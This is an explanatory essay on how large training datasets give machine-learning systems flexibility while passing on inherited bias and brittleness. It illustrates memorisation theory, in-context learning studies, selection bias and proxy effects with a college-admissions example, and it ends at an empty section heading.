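# How large training datasets make machine-learning systems flexible and pass on bias

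## What flexibility, inherited bias and brittleness mean

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to recorded examples instead of writing its instructions by hand. Lenders, employers, courts and universities use these programs to score and sort people. Engineers build the large language models behind today's chatbots by applying the same basic procedure to very large amounts of text. A program fitted to enough examples can give sensible answers in situations for which nobody wrote a rule. The examples may also contain prejudice, gaps and coincidences, and the program can carry these into its answers.

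A college that receives far more applications than its staff can read closely might score them with a points table: up to 60 points for exam grades, 20 for a relevant school subject and 20 for work experience. Anyone who scores below 70 is rejected. The table takes little work to use and gives identical entries identical scores, but it can't account for anything the admissions committee didn't foresee. An applicant who spent three years running the family farm scores nothing for work if the form asks for an employer's name. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a real case of this sort in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, from a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

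Now suppose the college tries another way. It holds 20,000 old application files, each with the decision that an admissions officer reached after reading it. The files are its training data, and the decision attached to each, "admitted" or "rejected", is the label. An engineer chooses the general form of a model, for instance a weighted sum of the entries in a file, and leaves the weights open. Training then searches for the weights that make this average as small as possible:

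(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of files, xᵢ the contents of file i, yᵢ its label and f(xᵢ) the model's output; the loss is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. The usual search method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. In *Getting Past Logic*, Grant and Wischik (2020) compare machine learning with older disputes about the role of logic in law, and they stress that the programmer only starts this process. The process itself tunes the weights, which number in the millions in modern systems. The formula measures how far the model's outputs differ from the officers' decisions and has no term for talent or merit.

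A model that could only reproduce the 20,000 old decisions would be useless to the college, which needs generalisation, meaning good answers on files outside the training data. To estimate it, engineers set aside perhaps 4,000 files, train the model on the other 16,000, and count how often it agrees with the officers on the 4,000. But both sets come from the same years and the same officers, and next year the college may start recruiting abroad, or the exam board may change its grading. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that the two parts of a split dataset resemble each other much more than they resemble the future population. A good score on the 4,000 files is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on a changed intake.

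The college could also predict first-year marks instead of officers' decisions. This would only partly remove the influence of the officers' opinions, because the college has marks only for applicants they admitted.

### Rules, standards and the attempt to program "reasonable"

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix the outcome in advance, from standards, which leave it to judgment. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) gives the usual example of a 55 mph speed limit, which is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. The points table is a rule, while the officers apply the standard "Admit those who will do well here." Most real laws lie somewhere between the two.

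Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. Rules take more work to write because the author has to decide their content beforehand. Standards leave that work until later, so they take more work to interpret and apply. Rules also tend to cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. A cut-off of 70, for example, excludes some applicants who would have thrived and admits some who will fail.

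*The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) uses the example of a town that wants fewer people to slip on snow to show why rules take effort to write. The town drafts a rule that whoever runs property along a public sidewalk must clear the sidewalk after a snowfall or pay $400. The draft doesn't say what happens if the snow stops at two in the morning, whether the thin ice left after shovelling counts, or when a snowfall that comes in waves has ended. To settle these questions, the drafters would need to know a good deal about storms, shovels and pedestrians. They could instead quickly write that sidewalks must be in "reasonable condition" and leave the rest to the courts.

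A programmer cannot leave unspecified cases to the courts, because conventional software needs its conditions spelled out. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) observes that nobody can list in advance what a reasonable person would do in every situation. Some of the law's vagueness is deliberate, since words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" leave room for context and changing social norms. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. Even plain rules can be hard to encode. Sheppard cites an experiment in which 52 programmers had to write code to enforce speed limits and made assumptions about points that the law did not settle.

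The "expert systems" of a few decades ago encoded specialists' reasoning step by step, and they failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reach a decision. Developers then began collecting labelled examples from people and using an algorithm to find a pattern that predicts the labels. This approach is appealing for applying a standard because nobody has to define "reasonable" or "promising applicant"; developers only need cases that a competent person has already decided. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends treating case law this way, as data to reason from and not as code to execute. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, Mackaay and Robillard used machine learning to predict judgments as early as 1974. Casey and Niblett go furthest in *The Death of Rules and Standards*,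 where they expect lawmakers to state broad goals and machines to translate these into "micro-directives", a vast catalogue of simple commands for every possible scenario.

Sheppard's own subject is the test for negligence in American law, under which a jury decides whether the defendant acted as a reasonably prudent person would have. The test allows several readings, which helps automation because some suit a computer better than others. Sheppard compares five readings, ranking each from 1 (best) to 5 on how little data it needs, how reliably a program could apply it, and how well it fits existing law.

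| Reading of "reasonable" | What a program would work out | Data | Reliability | Legal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conduct | Whether the defendant took less care than is usual | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Learned Hand test | Whether the precaution cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Convention | Whether most of the community take the precaution and expect it of others | 4 | 4 | 1 |
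| Moral judgment | What is right in the circumstances | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| "Deflationary" | What a jury would probably decide, judging by past verdicts | 1 | 1 (uncertain) | 5 |

The last row applies the college's second method to the courtroom. It predicts what jurors would decide and sets aside what the test means. It ranks first on data and, with a question mark, on reliability, because it needs only records of what juries did. It ranks last on legal fit because no court tells jurors to guess what jurors would say. As the machine replaces juries, it also runs out of new verdicts to learn from, so its predictions stay tied to past juries while roads, cars and habits change. A college that let its model decide everything would likewise run out of new human labels. Sheppard adds that, whichever reading is chosen, we would lose the discussion in which twelve citizens argue the matter out and give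 each other reasons.

Part of this account is out of date. Sheppard relied on forecasts that machines would need about three decades to narrow the gap with people on word meaning and another three on meaning in context. Sheppard also reported that Siri, when asked to set an alarm for "a reasonable wake-up time", could only prompt the user for the time. Five years later, Posner and Saran (2026) found in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every run of an experiment that included a standard, compared with 52% for federal judges. The point about stale verdicts still holds because it does not depend on those forecasts.

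### Coverage and discretion

People who call a learned system flexible may mean its coverage or its discretion. Coverage is the range of situations that appear in the training data often enough for the system to learn from them. Discretion is departing from the formal rule when a particular case seems to call for it.

The college's model gains coverage from its files. If 300 past applicants held a vocational diploma, the model can weigh that diploma together with grades, subject and age, though no committee ever wrote a line about it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) counts this among the advantages of algorithms over simple legal rules, which take in fewer factors and so lump unlike cases together. Coverage stops where the examples run out. An insurer, in an example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, can learn that one badly designed junction causes accidents only if enough of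 its customers live near it. (The conditions under which learning from past cases works are a matter for the theory below.)

An officer exercises discretion when they read that an applicant sat the exam two days after leaving hospital, ring the school to check, and set the cut-off aside. Even if the model has broad coverage, it can't do this when the file has no field for the hospital stay. An officer in their first week can make exceptions but has few past cases to draw on.

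Officials who deal with the public must treat like cases alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes this as a dilemma between rules and standards. Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory of "street-level algorithms" contrasts these officials with algorithms. As *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises it, an official can use discretion on a novel case as it arrives, while an algorithm gives an illogical answer and improves only later, through new data.

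That contrast is less sharp for a language model, which can read the applicant's letter about the hospital and isn't limited to a fixed list of fields. But it may still fail to make the right exception. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat discretion as a choice that the law leaves open within limits, so a system can go wrong by exceeding those limits or by failing to use the discretion it has. In their tests on criminal cases, the commercial models' errors tended towards the statute's default outcome, while those of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, tended towards grounds that the record did not support.

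Discretion can serve kindness or favouritism, so it is not good in itself. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied caseworkers' decisions about households in need of help. Simple decision rules reproduced part of the pattern, and the researchers took the rest to be discretion. Caseworkers typically used it only for households that would count as less vulnerable. Exceptions made out of kindness and favouritism look the same in the files, and a model trained on those files receives both as labels.

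### Two senses of bias, and brittleness

The technical meanings of "bias" cause much confusion. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value, E[θ̂] − θ. In machine learning, inductive bias is a model's built-in preference for some patterns over others, which it needs in order to generalize beyond its examples. O'Reilly's *Fairness and Bias* distinguishes both from societal bias, which concerns how people fare.

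A model can have no statistical bias and still have inherited bias, which is a systematic difference in the treatment of groups that it learned from its data. Suppose the college's officers admitted 40% of men and 25% of women with the same grades. A model whose estimates of the officers' behaviour average exactly 40% and 25% has a statistical bias of zero, but it has learned to treat men and women differently. If the women were as able as the men, the answers in the data are themselves biased, which is called label bias. Selection bias occurs when a person's chance of being in the data is related to what is being measured. For example, first-year marks exist only for applicants the officers admitted. Deleting the entry for sex may not help, because another entry, such as the name of a girls' school, can act as a proxy for it.

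Brittleness is a different fault, in which small or irrelevant changes in the input or its setting cause large errors. It need not treat any particular group unfairly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. The only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and in this pool of runners, those with bigger feet tend to be faster. The colour therefore predicts speed every season until the supplier changes its dyes. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on it, is called a shortcut. Their essay-marking example is closer to the college. A program that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may give marks quite close to those of human markers, but checking for certain words is a poor way to test whether an argument is coherent.

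A model can be brittle without being unfair between groups, or the reverse. Hand-written systems can have both faults too. The amputee's assessment is an example of brittleness, and a committee can introduce bias by writing its prejudices directly into a points table.

### The claim under examination

The learned system gets its flexibility and its faults from the same dataset. The college's model learned both to weigh a vocational diploma and to mark down women from the same files, and the training formula rewards it for matching either habit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that such imitation can be "both too much like human decision makers and too different from them". The weaker version of the claim that flexibility brings faults is that bias and brittleness come with it unless somebody takes steps to remove them. The stronger version is that no such step works without giving up some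 of the flexibility. The weaker version could be true and the stronger false if the college could correct the labels for women without changing what the model learns about diplomas.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this, each with limits. Studies that vary the training data can establish cause, but only for the models and datasets they test. Comparisons with human judges show where people and models differ, but cannot by themselves show who was right. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard grants. Changing one detail of a case, such as a name, isolates its effect without showing how often it matters in practice. Measurements of deployed systems capture real consequences but usually don't identify the cause, while documents and court filings can reveal the cause in a single system but not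 how common it is. Grant and Wischik add a limit that applies to nearly all testing of large models. Because these models have millions of weights, people judge them by their outputs on test data, and so learn only about the inputs that somebody thought to try.

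## Theory: how more examples widen the range of cases a model can handle

As the college adds files to its training data, the model's answers for familiar kinds of applicant become steadier, and kinds that were missing begin to appear in the data. Simple formulas describe both effects, but they don't explain how a language model can handle a task unlike any in its data. Researchers have studied that ability in models small enough to compare with exact mathematics.

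### What the answers converge to

The officers admitted some applicants and rejected others whose files had the same entries, say a vocational diploma, a B average and an age of 22. Each admission is labelled 1 and each rejection 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the label. If the officers admitted 40 out of 100 such applicants, the total loss for an output of f is 40(1−f)² + 60f², which is smallest at f = 0.4. A model that can give every combination of entries its own output will therefore learn to output the average label for each one.

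That average differs by chance from the share of such applicants the officers admit in the long run. If that share is q, the average over n independent files is typically off by about √(q(1−q)/n). For q = 0.4, this is about 10 percentage points with 25 files, 5 with 100 and 1 with 2,500. The college therefore needs four times as many files to halve the error. With more files, the average gets closer to what the officers do, whether or not they are right, so it reproduces any label bias more exactly.

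Treating each combination separately soon becomes impossible. Thirty yes-or-no entries allow more than a billion combinations, and 20,000 files can cover at most 20,000 of them. The model therefore has to use files with other combinations as well. A weighted sum, for instance, assumes that a diploma adds the same amount at any age, so every diploma holder's file helps to set the diploma's weight. This lets the model give an answer for combinations that never occurred in the files, but the accuracy of that answer depends on how well the assumption holds.

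### How many records it takes to include a rare case

Suppose one applicant in 100,000 finished school in a refugee camp and has no certificate. If p is the probability that a record describes such an applicant, the chance that none of n records does is (1−p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−p)ⁿ.

| Records | Chance that the type appears | Expected number of examples |
|---|---|---|
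| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Appearing is a low bar, though. Ten examples pin down an admission rate near 40% only to within about 15 points.

One such type hardly affects the college's overall accuracy, but there may be many of them. If 10,000 types each make up one case in 100,000, together they make up a tenth of all cases. A collection of 10,000 records would miss about nine-tenths of these types, so about 9% of new applicants would belong to a type absent from the data. A collection of a million records would miss fewer than one type on average.

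### Rare cases and memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that a model can become less accurate on new cases if it treats a type that appears exactly once in its training data as noise. The traditional advice in statistics is to do roughly that, since a model that fits every oddity tends to do worse on new cases.

Feldman describes data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of birds divided by species and viewpoint. A few are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Among n examples, some subpopulations will appear only once. A few of these have a true frequency of around 1/n, so more of their members will appear when the model is in use, and memorising the label of the one example improves accuracy on them. Others are far rarer, and memorising their labels improves accuracy very little. The learning algorithm can't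 distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so the best policy is to memorise both. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model usually gives it when trained with the example and rarely gives it when retrained without it.

The central result puts a price on not memorising:

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (number of single-occurrence examples that the model gets wrong)

Here the excess is measured against the best possible algorithm, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 samples from 50,000 types, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the samples belong to a type that appears only once. A learner that fails to fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% if there are ten equally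 common labels.

The proof needs several assumptions. The learner must have no advance information about which types are rare. The label of a lone example must be hard to predict from the rest of the data, and whatever the model stores about that example must carry over to others of its type. If some labels are wrong, the recorded label must still be the most likely one. The tail must also be heavy, because if few types have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring the lone examples adds very little error. The college may not meet all of these assumptions. If grades and subjects already predict how officers treat the refugee applicant, the model doesn't need to memorise that file.

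Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which protects privacy by limiting how much any one record can influence the model. Feldman cites experiments in which this method cut accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, and from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits. In other experiments, accuracy fell more for groups with fewer examples.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the result from labels to whole records. In one of their problems, records of the same type share some entries, and the rest are random. One record of a type isn't enough to distinguish the shared entries from the random ones, so a near-optimal model has to store most of the record, including irrelevant details. Their proof assumes that the types are independent, which they admit is a large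 simplification for language or images.

The problem for the college is that the label on the only file of its kind may record a careful decision, a slip or a prejudice, and the argument for memorising it is the same in each case. In the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that current theory groups valid rare cases with noise and errors. They argue that methods that suppress all of these discard the unusual cases on which fairness depends. They describe tests that might separate the valid cases from the rest, such as checking whether several models agree on the example. This is compatible with Feldman's proof, which in its basic form assumes that the types don't resemble each other. Real files do, and the resemblance gives some clue as to whether a strange file is a mistake.

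### From new cases to new tasks

A memorised example helps a model with other cases of the same kind. Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers.

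Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The model receives at most 15 examples, each a set of eight random inputs, x, with a target y = w·x + noise, and then has to predict the target for one more set of inputs. This is like scoring a college's sixteenth file after seeing 15 scored ones, when the college is unfamiliar and has its own points table. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a fixed pool of M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They varied M up to about a million and tested the models on tasks outside the pool.

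They compared the results with two ideal predictors. The first measures how well each task in the pool fits the examples so far and blends the tasks, giving task i a share proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is the task's total squared error and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks, but this one can only return mixtures of them. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples without using the pool, assuming only that large weights are less likely than small ones. It is the best predictor for new tasks.

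With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the trained model matched the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the pool grew, the model moved towards the second. The researchers then trained the models on more sequences from the same pool and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra data made the model worse at new tasks below this threshold and better at them above it. In a smaller model, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled when the number of weights per task doubled, which is slow compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible tasks.

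Above the threshold, the model has a higher training loss than the pool-based predictor would, even though training is meant to minimize that loss. The model can solve new tasks only because training doesn't reach the minimum. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process keeps the model from fitting the pool too closely, but they did not identify it.

This is compatible with Feldman's view that the best learner memorises, because the two problems differ. Feldman's new cases come from the same subpopulations as the old ones, and no common pattern predicts the label of a lone example. The regression tasks all share one form, so a model can work out a new task from the examples it is given, and sticking to the old tasks gets in the way. In college admissions, judging unusual applicants by a college's settled criteria is closer to Feldman's problem, while applying the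 criteria of a college the model has never dealt with is closer to the regression problem.

### What later work changed

Later studies have confirmed the effect of task diversity but disagree about its cause. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) reproduced it in three settings and explain it as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Memorising the pool of training tasks fits the training data better, but it is a more complex solution when the pool is large, and training favours simple solutions. At intermediate diversity, their models first learned the general method and then lost it as training went on. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, 2026) found evidence for two thresholds of task diversity in models trained on random sequences. Below the lower threshold, the model memorises.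 Between the two, the full general method appears but later gives way to memorising, and above the upper threshold it stays. They attribute the upper threshold to the model's limited capacity to store separate tasks.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, dispute the role of capacity. In their experiments, three main tasks took up 90% of the training data and a growing number of minor tasks shared the rest. When they held the amount of data per minor task constant, the switch to the general method did not occur in the range they could test. Making the model 16 times wider only delayed the switch. They conclude that models generalise because each task has little data. But when Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the data per task, their threshold did not change, so the explanation may depend on whether a few tasks dominate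 the data.

Yan and colleagues also found that one model can both recall known tasks and adapt to new ones, using nearly separate parts of its internal activity. In an experiment with loaded dice, disabling the part that recalls known tasks removed all of the model's gain from context on those tasks, but only 12% of its gain on new ones. Disabling the other part removed 96% of the gain on new tasks and 4% on known ones. If this held for large models, engineers could remove a particular memory without removing the ability to adapt, which would count against the stronger claim that flexibility and faults are inseparable. The researchers saw a similar arrangement in pretrained language models, but did not test disabling parts of them.

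How much task diversity hurts performance on training tasks also seems to depend on the type of learner. According to *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), greater task diversity made a kernel learner better at unseen tasks but worse at its training tasks. For a feature learner, the main effect was improvement on unseen tasks.

The number of tasks is also an incomplete measure of diversity, since a thousand tasks may all be alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented tasks as directions in ten-dimensional space and trained models only on those within a certain angle of a chosen direction. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the models failed outside the training region. Above that, they solved tasks in every direction, including the opposite one. In ten dimensions, however, the region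 within 120 degrees already contains about 94% of all directions, so the models had to extend their method only to a small, though distant, part of the space.

Experiments on real data also suggest that variety matters more than volume. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained 88 models on one table each and tested them on 107 other tables. During testing, the models' weights stayed frozen, and the models received labelled rows from the new table as context. A model trained only on images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table, predicted Californian house prices well. The number of columns in the training table was the best predictor of a model's performance, and the number of rows hardly mattered. In training, a model learns to predict one column at a time from some of the others, so extra columns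 multiply the number of possible tasks. Models trained on only five tasks did barely better than chance, but performance became good as the number of tasks rose to tens of thousands. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues think that the models learn a general skill of finding similar rows in the context and combining their answers.

Robotics experiments show the same pattern. In *RynnValue* (2026), adding new tasks kept reducing the error on unseen tasks, whereas adding more recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping. In *π0.7* (2026), removing the most varied fifth of the training data led to much worse results on unseen tasks than removing a random fifth. A college that doubles its files by adding another year of similar applicants should therefore expect its model to give steadier answers but become little better at handling unfamiliar cases.

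### When the future differs from the past

All of this depends on two conditions that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out and that Fagan (2022) applies to law in *The Un-Modeled World*. The first is a learnable regularity, a pattern that a machine can detect in the data. The second is contextual invariance, which means that the pattern recurs in sufficiently similar circumstances. Both formulas at the start of this section assume the second condition. The 1/√n error describes convergence on a habit that stays the same, and the coverage calculation treats p as constant. If the officers change their policy, a million old files give a very precise estimate of their old habit, not their current one. The regression experiments only partly relax the condition, because a new task there is still a weighted sum.

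Fagan illustrates the point with the board game Go. If a champion changed the rules so that pieces could be captured only at the edges of the board, they would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it retrained. Fagan expects machine learning to do well in static areas of law and to struggle where people keep innovating.

Fagan and Levmore (2019) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* that finely tuned rules derived from past data lose their advantage over standards when new variables appear. They were responding to the expectation that AI would let lawmakers replace standards with such rules. For example, if a county starts releasing defendants with ankle monitors, a bail model fitted to older records has no variable for the monitor, while a judge applying a loose standard can consider it immediately.

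Fagan and Levmore add that an omitted variable can reverse a pattern. Suppose 90 of the college's 100 diploma holders choose engineering, where 50% of diploma holders and 40% of other students pass their first year. The remaining ten take easier courses, where 90% of diploma holders and 80% of other students pass. Diploma holders do better in both groups, but overall only 54% of them pass, compared with 76% of other students. A model without a column for the course therefore learns that the diploma is a bad sign, and more files would only increase its confidence in that error.

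Current models weaken part of the argument, which rested on systems with a fixed list of inputs. The models of Shaheen and colleagues work, without retraining, on tables with columns that were not in their training data, so the county would need only a batch of decided cases with monitors instead of a new training set. It has no such cases on the first day, but a language model can still read a description of the monitor and reason about what it does, just as it can read an amended rule of go. Fagan and Levmore also thought that AI should not be expected to outperform humans in law, where huge datasets are rare. GPT-5's perfect score in Posner and Saran's experiment is evidence against this, but the experiment measured legal correctness, and bail also requires predicting who will come back to court.

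For that forecast, nobody can learn the effect of a truly new variable from old records, so a judge has to guess too. A standard is useful here because it leaves the answer open until evidence arrives, even if a language model applies it. The case for looser standards has therefore held up better than the case for having people apply them. Fagan and Levmore's proposal to combine people with AI keeps some force for a more practical reason, since somebody has to notice that the county now uses ankle monitors and tell the model.

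## Theory: why more data do not remove bias or brittleness

A bail model trained on old records makes errors in cases involving ankle monitors because the records contain none, and newer records would eventually fix that. But a larger dataset collected in the same way will still have faults that come from how people made the decisions, whom they kept records of or where they gathered the examples.

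### A biased panel with a million records

Suppose an earlier panel at the college admitted 90% of the qualified applicants from group A and 60% of the equally qualified applicants from group B. If an engineer estimates group B's rate from 100 records of qualified applicants, the standard error, or typical chance error, is about 4.9 percentage points. With a million records, it is about 0.05 points. The extra records make the engineer more certain of the 30-point gap but do not shrink it.

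The engineer can't tell from these files whether the gap is a fault, because a fair panel would have produced the same files if the B applicants had been weaker in some way that only the panel could see. Any statistic the engineer computes would have the same value in both cases, however many files there are. To decide between them, the college needs information from outside the dataset. For instance, a second panel could read a sample of the files without names or schools, or the college could find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere.

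Labels can also be wrong because of biases in how people answer questions. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) lists several, such as a tendency to agree and a preference for the first or last item on a list, and points out that none of them shrinks as the sample grows. Sometimes there may be no single right label. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Small choices about how many labellers had to agree produced very different datasets.

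### How a model can enlarge a skew

A model that outputs 0.9 for qualified A applicants and 0.6 for qualified B applicants copies the panel's skew exactly, but the college has to answer yes or no. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, show that the rule with the fewest expected errors always picks the more probable label. With these figures, the rule admits every qualified applicant from both groups, so the gap happens to vanish. Had the panel admitted only 45% of the qualified B applicants, the same rule would admit all the qualified A applicants and none of the qualified B applicants, widening the gap from 45 points to 100. Researchers call this bias amplification, and more data make it more consistent. With a true rate of 45%, a sample of 100 records would show a majority admitted by chance about one time in seven, and the rule would then admit the B applicants,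 but with a million records this practically never happens.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when this flip occurs, assuming unlimited data. In its model, the labels for group A are right, while each group B applicant who deserves a positive label gets a negative one with probability ν. If 90% of the qualified-looking applicants in each group deserve a positive label, the share of those in group B who receive one is 0.9 × (1−ν). The panel's 60% corresponds to ν = 1/3. Once ν passes 4/9, the share falls below half and the learner rejects all the qualified-looking applicants in group B.

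Missing records can have the same effect even if every label is right. In Blum and Stangl's illustration, a third of the people who look qualified fail, and the data include only a third of group B's successes. Out of 90 people in group B who look qualified, 60 succeed and 30 fail, but the data contain 20 successes and 30 failures. The learner therefore predicts failure for everyone in group B who looks qualified.

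A shortage of places also amplifies a skew. Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants from each group compete for 1,000 places. If the college kept the panel's proportions, 600 places would go to group A and 400 to group B. But a model that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of admission gives every A applicant 0.9 and every B applicant 0.6, so group A gets all 1,000 places.

### When the records cover the wrong people

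The panel's files at least include everyone who applied, whereas first-year marks suffer from selection bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that selection causes in an average:

error = ρ × √((N−n)/n) × σ

The error is the average among the people on record minus the average in the whole population. N is the size of the population and n is the number of people on record, so the middle term shrinks as the records approach complete coverage and is zero when n = N. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the quantity varies from person to person. If everyone had the same value, one record would be enough. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between the quantity and being on record. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N, but ρ may not be close to zero when people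 decide for themselves whether to answer a survey.

Meng's main example is the American presidential election of 2016. Suppose 1% of the roughly 230 million eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, report whom they support, with ρ = 0.005 and an evenly split electorate, so that σ = 0.5. The middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and the error is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, also 0.025, so the 2.3 million reports are about as accurate as 400 random ones.

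Even a correlation of 0.005 matters here, because it means that 1.05% of one candidate's supporters answer, compared with 0.95% of the other's. Someone who treated the records as a random sample would calculate a standard error of 0.03 percentage points and report a result about 76 standard errors from the truth.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the equivalent random sample, roughly n/(N−n) × 1/ρ². For a given ρ, this size depends on the fraction of the population on record, not the number of records. Even if half of the 230 million answered, a ρ of 0.05 would make their answers equivalent to a random sample of at most 400.

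Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the records alone, because the records contain no data on the people they leave out. They can work it out only when the true figure becomes known, as it does after an election. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official counts of first doses of the COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. People without a college degree were underrepresented in it, and its weighting did not correct for education. The Census Bureau's survey was weighted for education and race but was still 14 points too high. The third survey, a panel of about 1,000 people recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was much closer, and its margins of error included the official figure in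 10 of 11 rounds.

The problem persisted in the 2024 election. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans that matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as sex and race. The survey's large state samples were hardly more useful than its small ones for estimating Donald Trump's share of the vote.

| Dataset | People on record | Worth a random sample of |
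|---|---|---|
| Meng's example, 1% of eligible voters | 2,300,000 | about 400 |
| Facebook survey, April 2021 | 250,000 a week | fewer than 10 |
| 2024 election survey, California | 4,035 | 13 |
| 2024 election survey, Vermont | 85 | 12 |

Chooi then subtracted the error predicted from the 2016 value of ρ, and the typical error in a state fell from 13 points to 5. Adding respondents could not have achieved this reduction. The correction relied on outside knowledge of the bias, and it worked because the bias was similar in both elections.

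*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's argument to training data. At the college, suppose 20,000 people apply, 8,000 get in and 75% of these pass their first year, whereas 60% of all applicants would have passed. Then ρ is 0.25, and the 8,000 marks give an estimate of the overall pass rate only as accurate as one from 11 randomly chosen applicants. The officers were doing their job, which was to pick people who would pass. The better they do it, the less we can learn from the marks about the people they turned away.

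A model estimates many averages, one for each kind of file. Selection harms these less if the officers decided only on what is in the file, because admission is then unrelated to ability among applicants with identical files. An interview or a phone call to the school breaks this condition, because the officer admits the stronger of two applicants with identical files using information that the model doesn't have. Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded answers are right. When the college has a file on everyone, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the panel's gap of 30 points remains.

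### Why deleting the group column fails

The college might remove the entry for group and retrain. Suppose the groups are equally large and the applicants come from two schools, with group A making up 90% of the applicants from Northside and 10% of those from Southside. Without the group column, the model learns an average for each school:

- Northside: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%
- Southside: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%

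The school acts as a proxy for the group and preserves 24 of the 30 points. The change also harms some A applicants, because a qualified A applicant from Southside now scores 63% where the panel would have given 90%. If the file also contains a postcode that matches the group as often as the school does, and independently of the school, then an applicant whose school and postcode both point to B has a 98.8% probability of being in B. The gap between applicants whose school and postcode both point to A and those for whom both point to B is about 29 points.

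More files make weak proxies more useful for prediction. Suppose the admission rate for members of a certain sports club is two percentage points lower than for other applicants, only because more of the members belong to group B. With 100 files from members and 100 from other applicants, the chance error in the difference is about 7 points, too large for club membership to be a reliable predictor. With a million of each, the error is about 0.07 points, and membership becomes a dependable predictor of the panel's decisions. The college wants this same sensitivity to small patterns when the entry is a vocational diploma.

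Deleting the column also makes the gap harder to find. An engineer has to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to compare qualified applicants from the two groups or correct the labels for one group.

### When decisions produce the next dataset

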